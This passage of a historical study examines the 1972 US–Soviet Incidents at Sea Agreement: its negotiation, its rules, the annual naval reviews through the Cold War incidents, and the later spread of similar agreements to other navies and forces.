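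On 16 April 1968 the United States proposed talks on safety at sea. Less than six weeks later, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had been making close passes by the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Even after the crash, Moscow did not answer the proposal for more than two years.

On 10 November 1970 Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, an American diplomat in Moscow, that "competent organs" were now ready to meet. Klosson sent Washington two guesses about the reason. The first was a collision the evening before, in which two Soviet sailors died after a Soviet destroyer crossed ahead of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean. The second was that Moscow, which was about to release an American general whose light aircraft had strayed into Soviet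 Armenia in October, may have wanted to add a friendly gesture after a bad-tempered dispute.

Winkler dismisses the *Ark Royal* theory because no government bureaucracy reacts overnight. He thinks the general's case explains only the timing, and that Moscow had several longer-standing reasons to talk.

The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from about two million deadweight tons after the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and its ships were vulnerable to American interference. In the spring of 1972, shortly before the agreement was due to be signed, Washington considered responding to a North Vietnamese offensive by harassing Soviet ships bound for Cuba, according to Kissinger's memoirs.

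The Soviet navy also stood to gain at home. It had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and an agreement would give it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which none of the others had. Steve Kime, a former US naval attaché in Moscow, speculated that an agreement would also raise the navy's standing abroad by forcing the Americans to treat a weaker fleet as an equal.

Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, heard a more practical reason at a reception in Leningrad in October 1971. A senior Soviet captain told him that the Soviet navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships and feared that some lacked the maturity or skill to handle them. Congdon recalled this twenty years later. The Soviet captain was also speaking during negotiations in which his side wanted exact rules, and the officers' youth supported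 its case.

Winkler relies mainly on American recollections and cables and on Gorshkov's published writings, so it is hard to say which of these motives mattered most. But none of them required the Soviet navy to trust the American one, and most would have been just as strong if relations had been worse.

### The dispute over distances

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in mid-October 1971, the same week that the two governments announced Nixon's visit. John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation. The Soviet hosts assured the Americans that they would not meet the usual obstructions, because the Soviet navy was running the event. The two sides soon agreed on most issues. Their main disagreement was over minimum distances for ships and aircraft to keep from each other, which the Soviet delegation wanted and the Americans refused.

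A fixed distance would have given inexperienced captains a specific number to follow and made violations easier to prove. The Americans objected mainly because it would have made intelligence collection harder. US warships opened to visitors on hundreds of foreign port calls, while Soviet ships were much less accessible, so the Americans would have lost more information than the Soviets if both navies had to keep the same distance at sea.

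They also worried about setting a precedent for the international negotiations on the law of the sea. They presumably feared that if a navy could keep other navies a set distance from its ships, a government might use the same argument to keep them out of a stretch of ocean.

The second round of talks opened in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for Moscow. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that the agreement was possible only because the Soviet side accepted general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances between ships and aircraft, on the promise that it could raise distances again.

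The negotiators wrote that promise into the agreement, which set up a joint committee to consider the "practical workability of concrete fixed distances" and report to the first annual meeting (Raynova, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, 2016). The Soviet delegation raised fixed distances again at later reviews, but the Americans never changed their position.

Some American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably benign. Even if it was, the refusal may have made sense, because the Americans were worried about what their own navy would lose.

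The Americans also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. They probably wanted to protect secrets, since a navy can't complain about an underwater encounter without revealing where its own submarine was. The case for covering these encounters was that a collision under water could be as dangerous as one on the surface.

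Leaving out minimum distances and submarines made the agreement easier to accept, because neither navy had to give up a method of spying that it valued. It also left each captain to judge what was too close, and no rules covered encounters between two submerged submarines.

Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, and it took effect the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. It attracted much less attention than the missile agreements from the same summit.

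### The rules in one encounter

Article I defines the ships and aircraft that the agreement covers. The ships include naval auxiliaries as well as warships, so the crew of a Soviet electronic reconnaissance ship has the same duties as the crew of a destroyer. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) explains to American commanders that the rules apply to submarines only when they are on the surface.

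The table shows how the agreement would have applied if it had been in force when the *Hornet* and its escorts met the two Soviet destroyers in May 1967. The provisions come from Raynova and Pedrozo.

| Provision | What it would have required around the *Hornet* |
|---|---|
| Collision rules (Article II) | Both captains observe the Rules of the Road in letter and spirit |
| Keeping clear (Article III) | The *Walker* stops shouldering, and the Soviet ships stop testing how close they can pass |
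| Formations (Article III) | The Soviet captains do not hinder the American group's manoeuvres, and neither side's formations manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes with heavy traffic |
| Surveillance (Article III) | The *Veskii* may watch and photograph, but only from a distance that avoids the risk of collision |
| Simulated attacks (Article III) | No crew aims guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launches objects towards its ships or lights up their bridges |
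| Flying and resupply (Article III) | The Soviet ships keep well clear while the *Hornet* launches or lands aircraft or takes on fuel |
| Submarine exercises (Article III) | The American ships signal if they are exercising with a submerged submarine |
| Aircraft (Article IV) | Pilots approach with great caution and do not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them |
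| Signals and lights | The *Hornet* signals before it launches or lands aircraft, and aircraft show navigation lights in the dark |
| Advance notice (Article VI) | The Americans broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, such as live gunnery |
| Exchange of information | After the collision, the US Navy gives its account to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy gives its own to the American attaché in Moscow |
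| Annual review (Article IX) | Officers from the two navies meet to discuss how the agreement is working |

Pedrozo argues that Article II mattered because the modern collision rules were still under negotiation in May 1972 and did not take effect until 1977. But the article may still look unnecessary, because an earlier version was clearly in use in 1967, when the two crews quoted the rules at each other and the *Walker* cited one by number.

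The reference to the spirit of the rules was probably more useful, because a captain who insists on his right of way to cause a collision plainly violates that spirit, even if he follows the letter of the rules.

The surveillance clause lets the two navies keep spying on each other but bans manoeuvres "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". At sea, "embarrassing" a ship means getting in its way. The U.S. Navy notes that the ordinary collision rules do not fully cover a ship whose job is to follow another, a gap this clause filled.

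Sobolev could still have photographed the *Davidson*. But he and the *Walker*'s captain might have disagreed about whether 200 metres was a safe distance, and the agreement did not specify one.

Captains also needed signals they could understand without a common language. Under the agreement, they were to use the existing international code more often, and in 1974 the two navies added a special code of their own. A ship sends the signal YV1 to show that the next group comes from this special code.

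RU2 followed by a 5 means the ship will begin a turn to port, or left, in about five minutes. The *Gordyi*'s captain could have sent that before he turned in front of the *Walker*, giving the Americans time to slow down or to send MH1, the signal for asking a ship not to cross ahead. ZL1 means a signal has been received and understood, and ZL3 means it has been received but not understood.

Complaints sent through the attaché channel stay between the two navies at first. The U.S. Navy tells its commanders that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", which must go through diplomatic channels. In 1967 the Americans had immediately made a diplomatic protest, and a leading congressman was soon talking about gunfire. Under the agreement, an admiral could complain about a Soviet captain without involving the State Department or the newspapers, and the other side could reply without making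 a public concession.

The 2008 instruction calls for crews to support a complaint with a written chronology of positions, courses, speeds and signals, along with charts that reconstruct the encounter. It recommends video with part of the photographer's own ship in the foreground for perspective, because the close-ups that intelligence officers like are of limited use in showing which ship moved towards the other. Commanders have 15 working days to send a detailed report, which their navy can use at the annual review.

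### Merchant ships, 1973

The first annual review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers not to boast, not to look for secrets and to be completely honest with the Russians. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* recounts that Weinel himself then told a lie.

The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection in New York, and the delegation's head, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was. Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was.

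The review led to a protocol on non-military ships, which took effect when the two sides signed it on 22 May 1973, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas, protocol to agreement* (1973). Winkler writes that it extended the agreement to merchant ships, but it did so only partly. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as a promise by each side not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The two governments also had to tell their merchant captains about the agreement, but it did not require the captains to do anything, not even use the special signals.

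The protocol partly met Gorshkov's complaint about how American warplanes behaved around Soviet cargo ships. A pilot could no longer practise an attack on a freighter, but he could presumably still follow it at a safe distance. The Soviet navy did not get fixed distances.

This widened the agreement's scope slightly, since the main rules of 1972 had dealt with the two sides' armed forces. But it mostly applied an existing ban to more ships and gave no new powers to the annual meeting or anyone else, so it fits Schmitter's idea of a marginal change fairly well.

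### What the agreement does not contain

The agreement does not declare friendship or describe either government's intentions, and it does not limit the size or weapons of either navy. In another paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command collection, Mary Glantz writes that the Soviet effort to build a surface fleet that could challenge the Americans worldwide began in 1972, the year the agreement was signed. Gorshkov, one of the leaders of that effort, could sign the agreement and keep building the fleet without breaking any promise.

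The rules apply only on and over the high seas, and only between the two signatories. They would not have covered a repeat of the *Ark Royal* collision, because the carrier was British.

The agreement doesn't provide for inspectors either, and it hardly needs them, because both crews are present when one ship cuts across another's bow. They can photograph what happens and record each other's signals. Checking a limit on missiles, by contrast, can mean finding out what is happening deep inside a rival's territory. The crews may still disagree about who caused a collision, as they did in 1967, and the agreement provides no neutral judge.

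The agreement has no penalties for breaking its rules. A navy can complain through the attaché and present its evidence at the annual review, but it cannot demand compensation under the agreement, and only a captain's own superiors can decide whether to punish him.

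## How the naval agreement outlived détente, 1973–1991

INCSEA had no penalties to enforce it, so it depended on naval officers continuing to meet and answer each other's complaints. Between 1973 and 1988, a war, an invasion, a destroyed airliner, three collisions and a killing could each have given a government an excuse to drop the agreement, although most of these events fell wholly or partly outside it.

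### The Mediterranean, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than five months after the first annual review. The United States was arming Israel, the Soviet Union was arming the Arab states, and both navies sent more ships to the eastern Mediterranean. On 25 October Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world because it feared Soviet troops were about to go to Egypt.

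Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, treats this war as the agreement's first major test and concludes that it passed. The test was limited. In the open Mediterranean, the agreement barred a Soviet captain from aiming his guns at an American carrier or getting in its way while aircraft were landing. But he could follow the carrier all day with missiles that could reach it, because no article limited how many ships a navy sent or how ready they were to fire. Governments could also still threaten each other by moving their fleets, as Johnson had done in 1967. The agreement could only make it less likely that a collision or a misread manoeuvre would start the fighting.

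The second review went ahead in Moscow the following year despite the war. Admiral Alekseyev, who had lost his luggage on the way to the first review, met Vice Admiral Weinel at the aircraft. Weinel noticed that nearly everyone in the Soviet reception party was checking the time. According to Winkler, Weinel's bags arrived in about four minutes and sixteen seconds, and Alekseyev proudly told him he could pick them up.

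### What the officers did at a review

The meetings alternated between the two capitals. In the 1970s they lasted about ten days, including a tour for the visitors, and an admiral led each delegation. The Soviet navy sent many of the same people year after year, so the Americans often faced officers who remembered the previous year's arguments.

The delegates took up the complaints that the attachés had not settled, using the crews' records as evidence. They could also look for patterns in the year's complaints. One close pass might be a young captain's mistake, but if the same manoeuvre appeared in several reports from different oceans, somebody had probably ordered or at least tolerated it, and the admirals across the table could stop it.

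At a news conference in 1983, three weeks after that year's review, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped" (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Soviets, in turn, disliked the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers that flew out towards American exercises, and Lehman said the US Navy had changed its procedures to meet their concerns. His overall assessment was that it had "worked very well".

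Lehman was building a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy and had little reason to flatter it. That makes his praise useful evidence, though he was also defending a process his own department ran. He didn't name the practices that stopped, so readers can't tell from his remarks how quickly they stopped or whether they came back.

Winkler's 1996 paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command adds that Soviet delegates were willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules. That is easier between officers in a closed room than in reply to a public protest. However, the reviews did not settle the dispute over fixed distances. Rush, reviewing Winkler's 2017 book *Incidents at Sea*, notes that the delegations got stuck in disputes over definitions while mishaps at sea continued.

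### Afghanistan and the *Harlan County*

The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. INCSEA did not cover land wars, but officials in the office of the US secretary of defense considered postponing the 1980 review or moving it from Moscow to a neutral city such as Vienna.

In the spring of 1980 the United States sent a tank landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. It claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. US Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. If the American account was right, the agreement covered these acts, because it allowed the *Harlan County* to watch the exercises from a safe distance and required the Soviet crews to tolerate this.

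The review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. On 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley wrote to the Pentagon's international security office, recommending that it approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the meeting. He said the Soviets could claim that the United States had breached the agreement by delaying and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so a navy that had just suffered some ought to use it. The Americans took his advice, and two weeks later their delegation was in Moscow complaining about the *Harlan County*.

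Cifrino had found a feature that protects this kind of agreement. A navy that cancels the review in protest gives up its best chance to complain just when it has most to complain about, whereas a government that cancels a trade deal or a cultural exchange gives up a benefit. This protection only works when the complaint concerns the navies themselves, so it gave the Americans no reason to meet Soviet admirals when their complaint was about Afghanistan.

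Washington showed its anger about Afghanistan by cutting back on hospitality. According to a memorandum that L. Paul Bremer of the State Department sent to the White House in April 1981, now in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file, the Americans had shortened the 1980 talks from ten days to five and dropped the usual tour. The delegation that went to Moscow declined the lavish outings beyond the capital, although the two sides still hosted dinners for each other. The Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

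### Reviews without the tours

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, promising a harder line towards Moscow. In a memorandum to the White House, Bremer recommended holding that year's review in the same shortened form. He wrote that the two navies had held the talks every year "without fail", whatever the state of relations, and that the agreement was in the American interest.

Chris Shoemaker, a National Security Council official, reported that Dennis Blair thought it would be a mistake to cancel the talks. Blair, who had followed them throughout their history and attended one session, considered them businesslike and free of ideology. He noted that they were the only standing channel between the two navies and that both sides generally kept to the rules. He also thought the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Shoemaker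 added that the talks were limited in scope and that it was desirable to keep some public contact with Moscow. The national security adviser, Richard Allen, was to tell Bremer to go ahead.

The agreement's narrowness also helped it inside the American government. An official who wanted to be tough on the Soviet Union could approve five days of talks about ship handling without seeming to approve of anything else.

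The 1979 review took place at the National War College, and the Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport. In 1981 the Americans held the talks at a naval reserve centre in Anacostia, in Washington, and took the Soviets to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in suburban Virginia. In 1982 the meeting moved to Moscow, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside the city. Winkler calls this the "saltines and seltzer" format, but reports that the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial.

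This was a mild form of linkage. Weinberger could make the visits less enjoyable to protest Soviet conduct elsewhere, while the officers kept handling the complaints.

### An airliner and a carrier

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. INCSEA did not protect the airliner, because its rules on aircraft governed how the two signatories' military planes behaved over the high seas. When American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with them. The agreement covered the American ships but not the Japanese ones, since Japan was not a party.

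The United States protested through the naval channel. Foley, who three years earlier had been ready to see a review postponed, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who had taken part in many reviews, considered the harassment a very severe challenge to the agreement. At the next review, in May 1984, he found the Soviet delegation open about what its ships had done and anxious to restore confidence.

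This is better evidence that the agreement reduced danger than any general claim about declining incidents, because the Americans complained about a particular kind of conduct and it stopped. But the account comes from American officers remembering a success, and without the Soviet orders nobody can be sure that the conduct stopped because of the complaint.

Two months before that review, on 21 March 1984, a Soviet submarine hit the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan. The National Interest's *In 1984, a Russian Nuclear Attack Submarine Smashed into a U.S. Navy* (2019) places the collision about 150 miles east of South Korea, during joint naval exercises. The carrier's escorts had followed the submarine for several days but apparently lost it. According to Time's *Too Close an Encounter*, the submarine grazed the bottom of the carrier while trying to pass underneath, and helicopters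 found it the next morning, dented and heading home on the surface at three knots.

If *Time* reported the submarine's position correctly, the collision fell outside the agreement, which applied to submarines only when they were on the surface. The agreement protected the *Kitty Hawk* but did not yet cover the submarine that hit it, so the gap in the rules for submerged submarines also put surface ships at risk. Had the submarine been slightly higher, it might have torn open a carrier with thousands of people aboard. The review still took place on time, and there is no sign that the collision disrupted it.

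### Major Nicholson and the missed review

The most serious interruption came when a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army liaison officer, in East Germany on 24 March 1985. According to NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks*, Washington called the shooting unprovoked, while Moscow claimed that Nicholson had been illegally photographing a military installation and was running away. INCSEA did not apply on land, but within days the two governments agreed that their army commanders in Europe would meet to discuss how to avoid such incidents.

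Moscow did not apologise or pay compensation to Nicholson's family, and Weinberger decided to use the naval review due in Washington that June to show his anger. The Pentagon announced that it would cut back or eliminate the review's social events. The Soviets then cancelled the meeting without a formal explanation. It was the first time the meeting had not been held on schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. Both governments still described the talks as important and agreed to look for another date.

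The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed Weinberger for a cancellation that it said he should have foreseen. It reported that he had not consulted the secretary of state, George Shultz, or the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and that the Navy itself had protested. The editorial was hostile to his decision, but by its account the officers who had to deal with Soviet warships wanted the full meeting, and Weinberger, a civilian with a wider quarrel with Moscow, overruled them.

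The Soviets had accepted similar cuts in 1981, so it isn't clear why they stayed away in 1985. Perhaps they objected more this time because they were being punished for something their army had done. Blair's remark about the membership badge suggests another reason. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement for setting it apart from the other Soviet services, while the Americans regarded it as technical. If the visit was partly a mark of status, Weinberger's cancellation of the dinners took away something the Soviet navy came for, though he may have thought he was leaving the substance alone.

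The linkage didn't produce an apology that summer either. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985* reported that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, expressed regret to Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, in 1988, when relations were much better. By then the naval officers were meeting again.

### Two collisions in the Black Sea

In March 1986 the American cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* sailed into Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. They were exercising innocent passage, the right of a ship to cross a foreign country's territorial waters if it does nothing to threaten that country. Soviet warships warned them and Moscow lodged a diplomatic protest. On 12 February 1988 the same two ships returned, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018) describes the Soviet frigate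 *Bezzavetny* running along the *Yorktown*'s side to force it out.

INCSEA applied on the high seas, and the two governments were arguing about what a warship could do closer to shore, so the incident was not a failure of the agreement, despite its resemblance to 1967. The captains were carrying out government policy rather than taking risks on their own initiative. The Americans had come to assert a legal right under a Freedom of Navigation programme that Jimmy Carter had begun in 1979, and the Soviets had come to deny it.

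The delegates discussed the case anyway. At the review that summer, a Soviet admiral complained that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who represented the United States, agreed and afterwards recommended that his own side back off. *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney 2019), another review of Winkler's book, describes an implicit exchange that followed at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, in which the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

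Mustin's role was remarkable because he took an adversary's complaint home and argued for it. But the review alone did not settle the dispute. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was also seeking better relations with Washington on nearly everything, and diplomats still had to agree on the law.

The agreement's text still covered only the high seas, but discussion at the annual meetings went further, which also complicates the claim that the agreement stayed narrow. According to Winkler's dissertation, after Afghanistan and KAL 007 the reviews were the only direct contact between the two militaries, and the officers used them to discuss other matters of concern. A working forum tends to take on other topics, especially when other channels have closed. The officers gained no new authority from these wider discussions.

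The ordinary complaints procedure was still in use in September 1989, when a Soviet destroyer practising gunnery south of Crete fired a shell that burst in front of an American P-3 patrol aircraft and jolted it. The US Navy protested at once through the agreement's channel, and within days the Soviet side expressed regret and said the crew had not meant to endanger anyone. A Navy spokesman called the matter "satisfactorily closed" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Apologize for Firing Shell Near U.S. Plane*). Even so, Yazov raised the near miss with the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, because the agreement did not bar a surveillance plane from passing so close to a warship. Seventeen years of reviews had not resolved the old argument over fixed distances.

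McKinney writes that by the end of the Cold War the annual meetings had become almost a formality, because the two sides had less to complain about.

### Did incidents fall?

Almost everyone who has written about the agreement says they did, but few give numbers. Bogart, in *Book Review*, reports the totals from the list in Winkler's book, which are the closest thing to a count. The other claims in the table are judgements.

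| Whose claim | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, 1981, in the Reagan Library file | Dangerous incidents involving ships since the agreement | "Dramatically reduced" |
| Lehman, 1985, quoted by FAS | Frequency of incidents compared with the 1960s and early 1970s | "Way down" |
| Winkler | The agreement's first decade compared with the years before it | A substantial drop |
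| Hampton Roads Naval Museum | The 1970s, then the 1980s | A steep fall, then a resurgence, most notably after KAL 007 |
| Winkler's list, in Bogart | 1945–1972: hostile encounters with Soviet forces or those of Soviet clients, at sea and in the air | About 250 |
| Winkler's list, in Bogart | Since 1972: reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies | Over 300 |

The list averages roughly nine entries a year before the agreement and seven a year from 1972 to 2016, and the later figure includes China. The last two rows show a higher total for the second period only because it is much longer. The list probably understates the improvement, because once the navies had a procedure for complaints, crews had a reason to report encounters that an earlier captain might have ignored.

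In another way, it exaggerates the agreement's effect. The worst violence came in air battles between 1945 and 1960 that killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators. Those clashes declined after 1960 because satellites began to replace the American planes that had been probing Soviet defences, not because of INCSEA. The fair comparison is with the late 1960s, when the Soviet navy was already operating far from home, but the only evidence for those years is general statements by American officials and historians.

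Fewer encounters may explain why there were fewer incidents in the first few years, since many of the dangerous moments of the 1960s took place off Vietnam and the American part in that war ended in 1973. But according to Winkler's dissertation, changes in American policy and strategy brought the two navies into greater contact after several quiet years. A State Department cable of April 1981, also in the Reagan Library file, shows this happening in the Indian Ocean. Until 1978 the United States had kept only a small permanent force there, with occasional visits from carriers. After the Iranian revolution and the invasion of Afghanistan, it kept two carrier groups in the area, while the Soviet force in March 1981, about 25 to 30 ships, was no smaller than usual.

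If incidents in the mid-1980s were still well below their late-1960s level, as Lehman said, a shortage of encounters between the two navies is a poor explanation for the drop.

The timing of incidents at sea doesn't support the idea that they became less frequent because the Soviet navy lost interest in challenging the Americans. Mary Glantz's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command measures that interest by the number of articles on naval strategy in Soviet military journals, which peaked between 1972 and about 1980 and then declined. Incidents fell during the peak and rose again during the decline. The number of articles is an indirect measure, though, and Soviet shipyards kept building after it fell.

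Détente is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in incidents. Incidents fell in the 1970s, when relations were good, and rose in the 1980s, when they were bad, as one would expect if captains responded to politics and ignored the agreement. The young Soviet commanders who had worried their superiors in 1971 were also gaining experience every year, which may also have reduced incidents. The museum's verdict that the fall was "a direct result of the agreement" is therefore too confident. Politics probably explains much of the rise and fall, but the agreement may explain why the bad years of the 1980s were not as bad as the late 1960s. The best evidence for this is the behaviour that stopped after a complaint.

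### Why it lasted

The American political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published the best-known early explanation of why the agreement lasted, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, in *International Security* in spring 1985. A few weeks later the Soviets cancelled the review. Between them, Lynn-Jones and Winkler attribute the agreement's survival to shared danger, reciprocity, the professionalism of the two navies, low publicity and the absence of quarrels about verification, though some of these factors explain more than others.

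The danger both navies faced gave them a reason to want rules, but they still needed a way to make sure the rules were followed. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, who took part in the 1980 review, wrote that neither country wanted an imprudent officer to damage its ships or to turn an incident into a confrontation between governments. The danger was just as real in May 1967, yet it didn't stop two Soviet destroyers and the *Walker* from colliding.

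Reciprocity helps explain why the agreement lasted. Each navy regularly sailed within reach of the other, so a fleet that harassed its rival could expect the same treatment. Both sides also had concessions to offer. The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers, and the Soviets gave up some of their own practices. Both navies would have had much less reason to keep taking part if one had always been the offender and the other always the victim.

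According to Rush, Winkler puts much weight on a natural bond between mariners. The luggage story and Mustin's sympathy for a Soviet complaint both fit that argument. But any such bond also existed in the 1960s, when Zumwalt was enjoying his game of chicken. Senior officers began to meet every year only in 1972, when they also gained a joint procedure to look after. This gave each navy its own interest in the meetings, since the Soviet officers got standing at home and the Americans got a way to stop harassment. In 1985 the US Navy was prepared to object to its own secretary of defense.

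Low publicity made compromise easier. William D. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the quick negotiations of 1971 and 1972 to naval staffs who kept them away from political attention. The only review that failed to meet on time was the one a politician had used to make a public point. But secrecy wasn't essential, since Lehman discussed the 1983 review in front of reporters without apparent harm.

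The navies also avoided the arguments about cheating that plagued missile treaties. Both crews could see dangerous manoeuvres, so neither side had to wonder whether the other was hiding hundreds of violations.

This account rests heavily on American testimony. McKinney criticises Winkler for interviewing nearly every important American but using almost no Russian sources. As a result, it is hard to know whether Soviet officers agreed that their ships were usually at fault, or whether they thought harassment was a useful signal. The American accounts of Soviet motives are plausible, and some come from men who sat across the table from the Soviets for years, but they are still one side's opinion of the other.

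### A change in the form of confrontation

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University in China, takes a less favourable view of the agreement. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he used American records of the negotiations to argue that each government cared more about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims than about working together to solve a common problem. In his view, the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" and did not ease the tension between them.

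Most of his argument is right, and the American refusal to accept fixed distances fits it well. The two navies kept shadowing each other, and the US Navy later sent ships into waters where it knew the Soviets would object. Relations between the governments worsened for years while the reviews continued. There is little evidence that the agreement brought the two countries closer before Gorbachev.

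The word "merely" is harder to accept, because the navies had set out to change the form of confrontation, and such a change is also what Etzioni meant by an encapsulated conflict. It matters greatly to a crew whether the destroyer alongside is taking photographs or trying to cross their ship's bow. Zhang's argument counts against people who present INCSEA as a step towards reconciliation, but much less against the claim that two hostile fleets became somewhat less likely to start a war by accident.

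## Whether cooperation spread, 1971–1991

By 1991 Washington and Moscow had signed at least four more agreements meant to prevent an accidental war, and eight other Western navies had rules with the Soviet navy much like INCSEA's. The texts of the hotline agreement and INCSEA barely changed, but officials gave the hotline new duties and copied the naval rules for other forces and other countries.

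### Accidents and missile launches

On 30 September 1971, eight months before INCSEA, the two governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It grew out of the SALT talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early discussions alongside the main negotiations showed that both delegations were worried about accidents, so they set up a second group in addition to the one working on the hotline. The second group dealt with what each government should tell the other after a nuclear incident.

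Under the agreement, each government must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless. Each government must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. These duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, which each government judges for itself. Urgent notices go mainly over the hotline. The two governments also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

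These duties did not fit every accident. On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Brezhnev complained to Carter a few days later. The system had detected no real object and no outsider had interfered with it, so Washington could have argued that it did not have to notify Moscow.

Exactly five years after signing the agreement, the two governments added a protocol on immediate notifications (National Security Archive, 1977). The next substantial addition came in September 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), the centres use similar communications equipment to the hotline but are separate from it. The centres exchange the notices that arms control and confidence-building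 agreements require, while the hotline is for heads of government.

John Warner, one of the two senators who had campaigned for such centres, had signed INCSEA as Secretary of the Navy. Haas expected cooperation to spread through people like Warner, who had seen one joint arrangement work and wanted another.

The centres soon had more notices to send. FAS points out that the earlier agreements did not require notice of many missile launches. Under SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, a country did not have to give notice if it launched one land-based missile at a time within its own territory, or if it launched missiles from a submarine. The Soviet Union could therefore test a missile from Plesetsk, near the White Sea, to Kamchatka, on the Pacific, without telling anyone.

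In 1982 Reagan proposed advance notice of all launches of both kinds. Negotiators wrote similar procedures into the draft of START, the treaty to reduce strategic weapons, and the two governments signed them as a separate agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. According to PNND's *Agreement Between the United States and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The other side's radar crews then know that the missile is a test. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls the agreement a model for technical measures that survive extreme political tension, but that praise rests on the years after 1991, since tension was falling in May 1988.

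Both the accident rules and the launch notices began in negotiations on limiting missiles. Diplomats found them easier to finish than the main treaty and signed them first. This is the reverse of spillover, in which a small technical agreement is supposed to lead governments to a large one.

### Other navies and other forces

When the Soviet destroyer hit the *Ark Royal* in 1970, Britain had no agreement with Moscow on conduct at sea, and it did not sign one until July 1986. West Germany followed in 1988, France, Canada and Italy in 1989, and the Netherlands, Spain and Norway in 1990. These agreements copied the American one closely, including its rules on simulated attacks and its regular meetings.

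Other governments had copied the hotline much sooner. The Arms Control Association dates the Paris–Moscow link to 1966 and the London–Moscow link to 1967.

The Americans and Soviets also extended the idea beyond their navies. In June 1989 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect on 1 January 1990. It applied to all their armed forces when they operated near each other, and dealt with four dangers:

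- troops, ships or aircraft straying into the other country's territory
- lasers that could injure people or damage equipment
- interference with command networks
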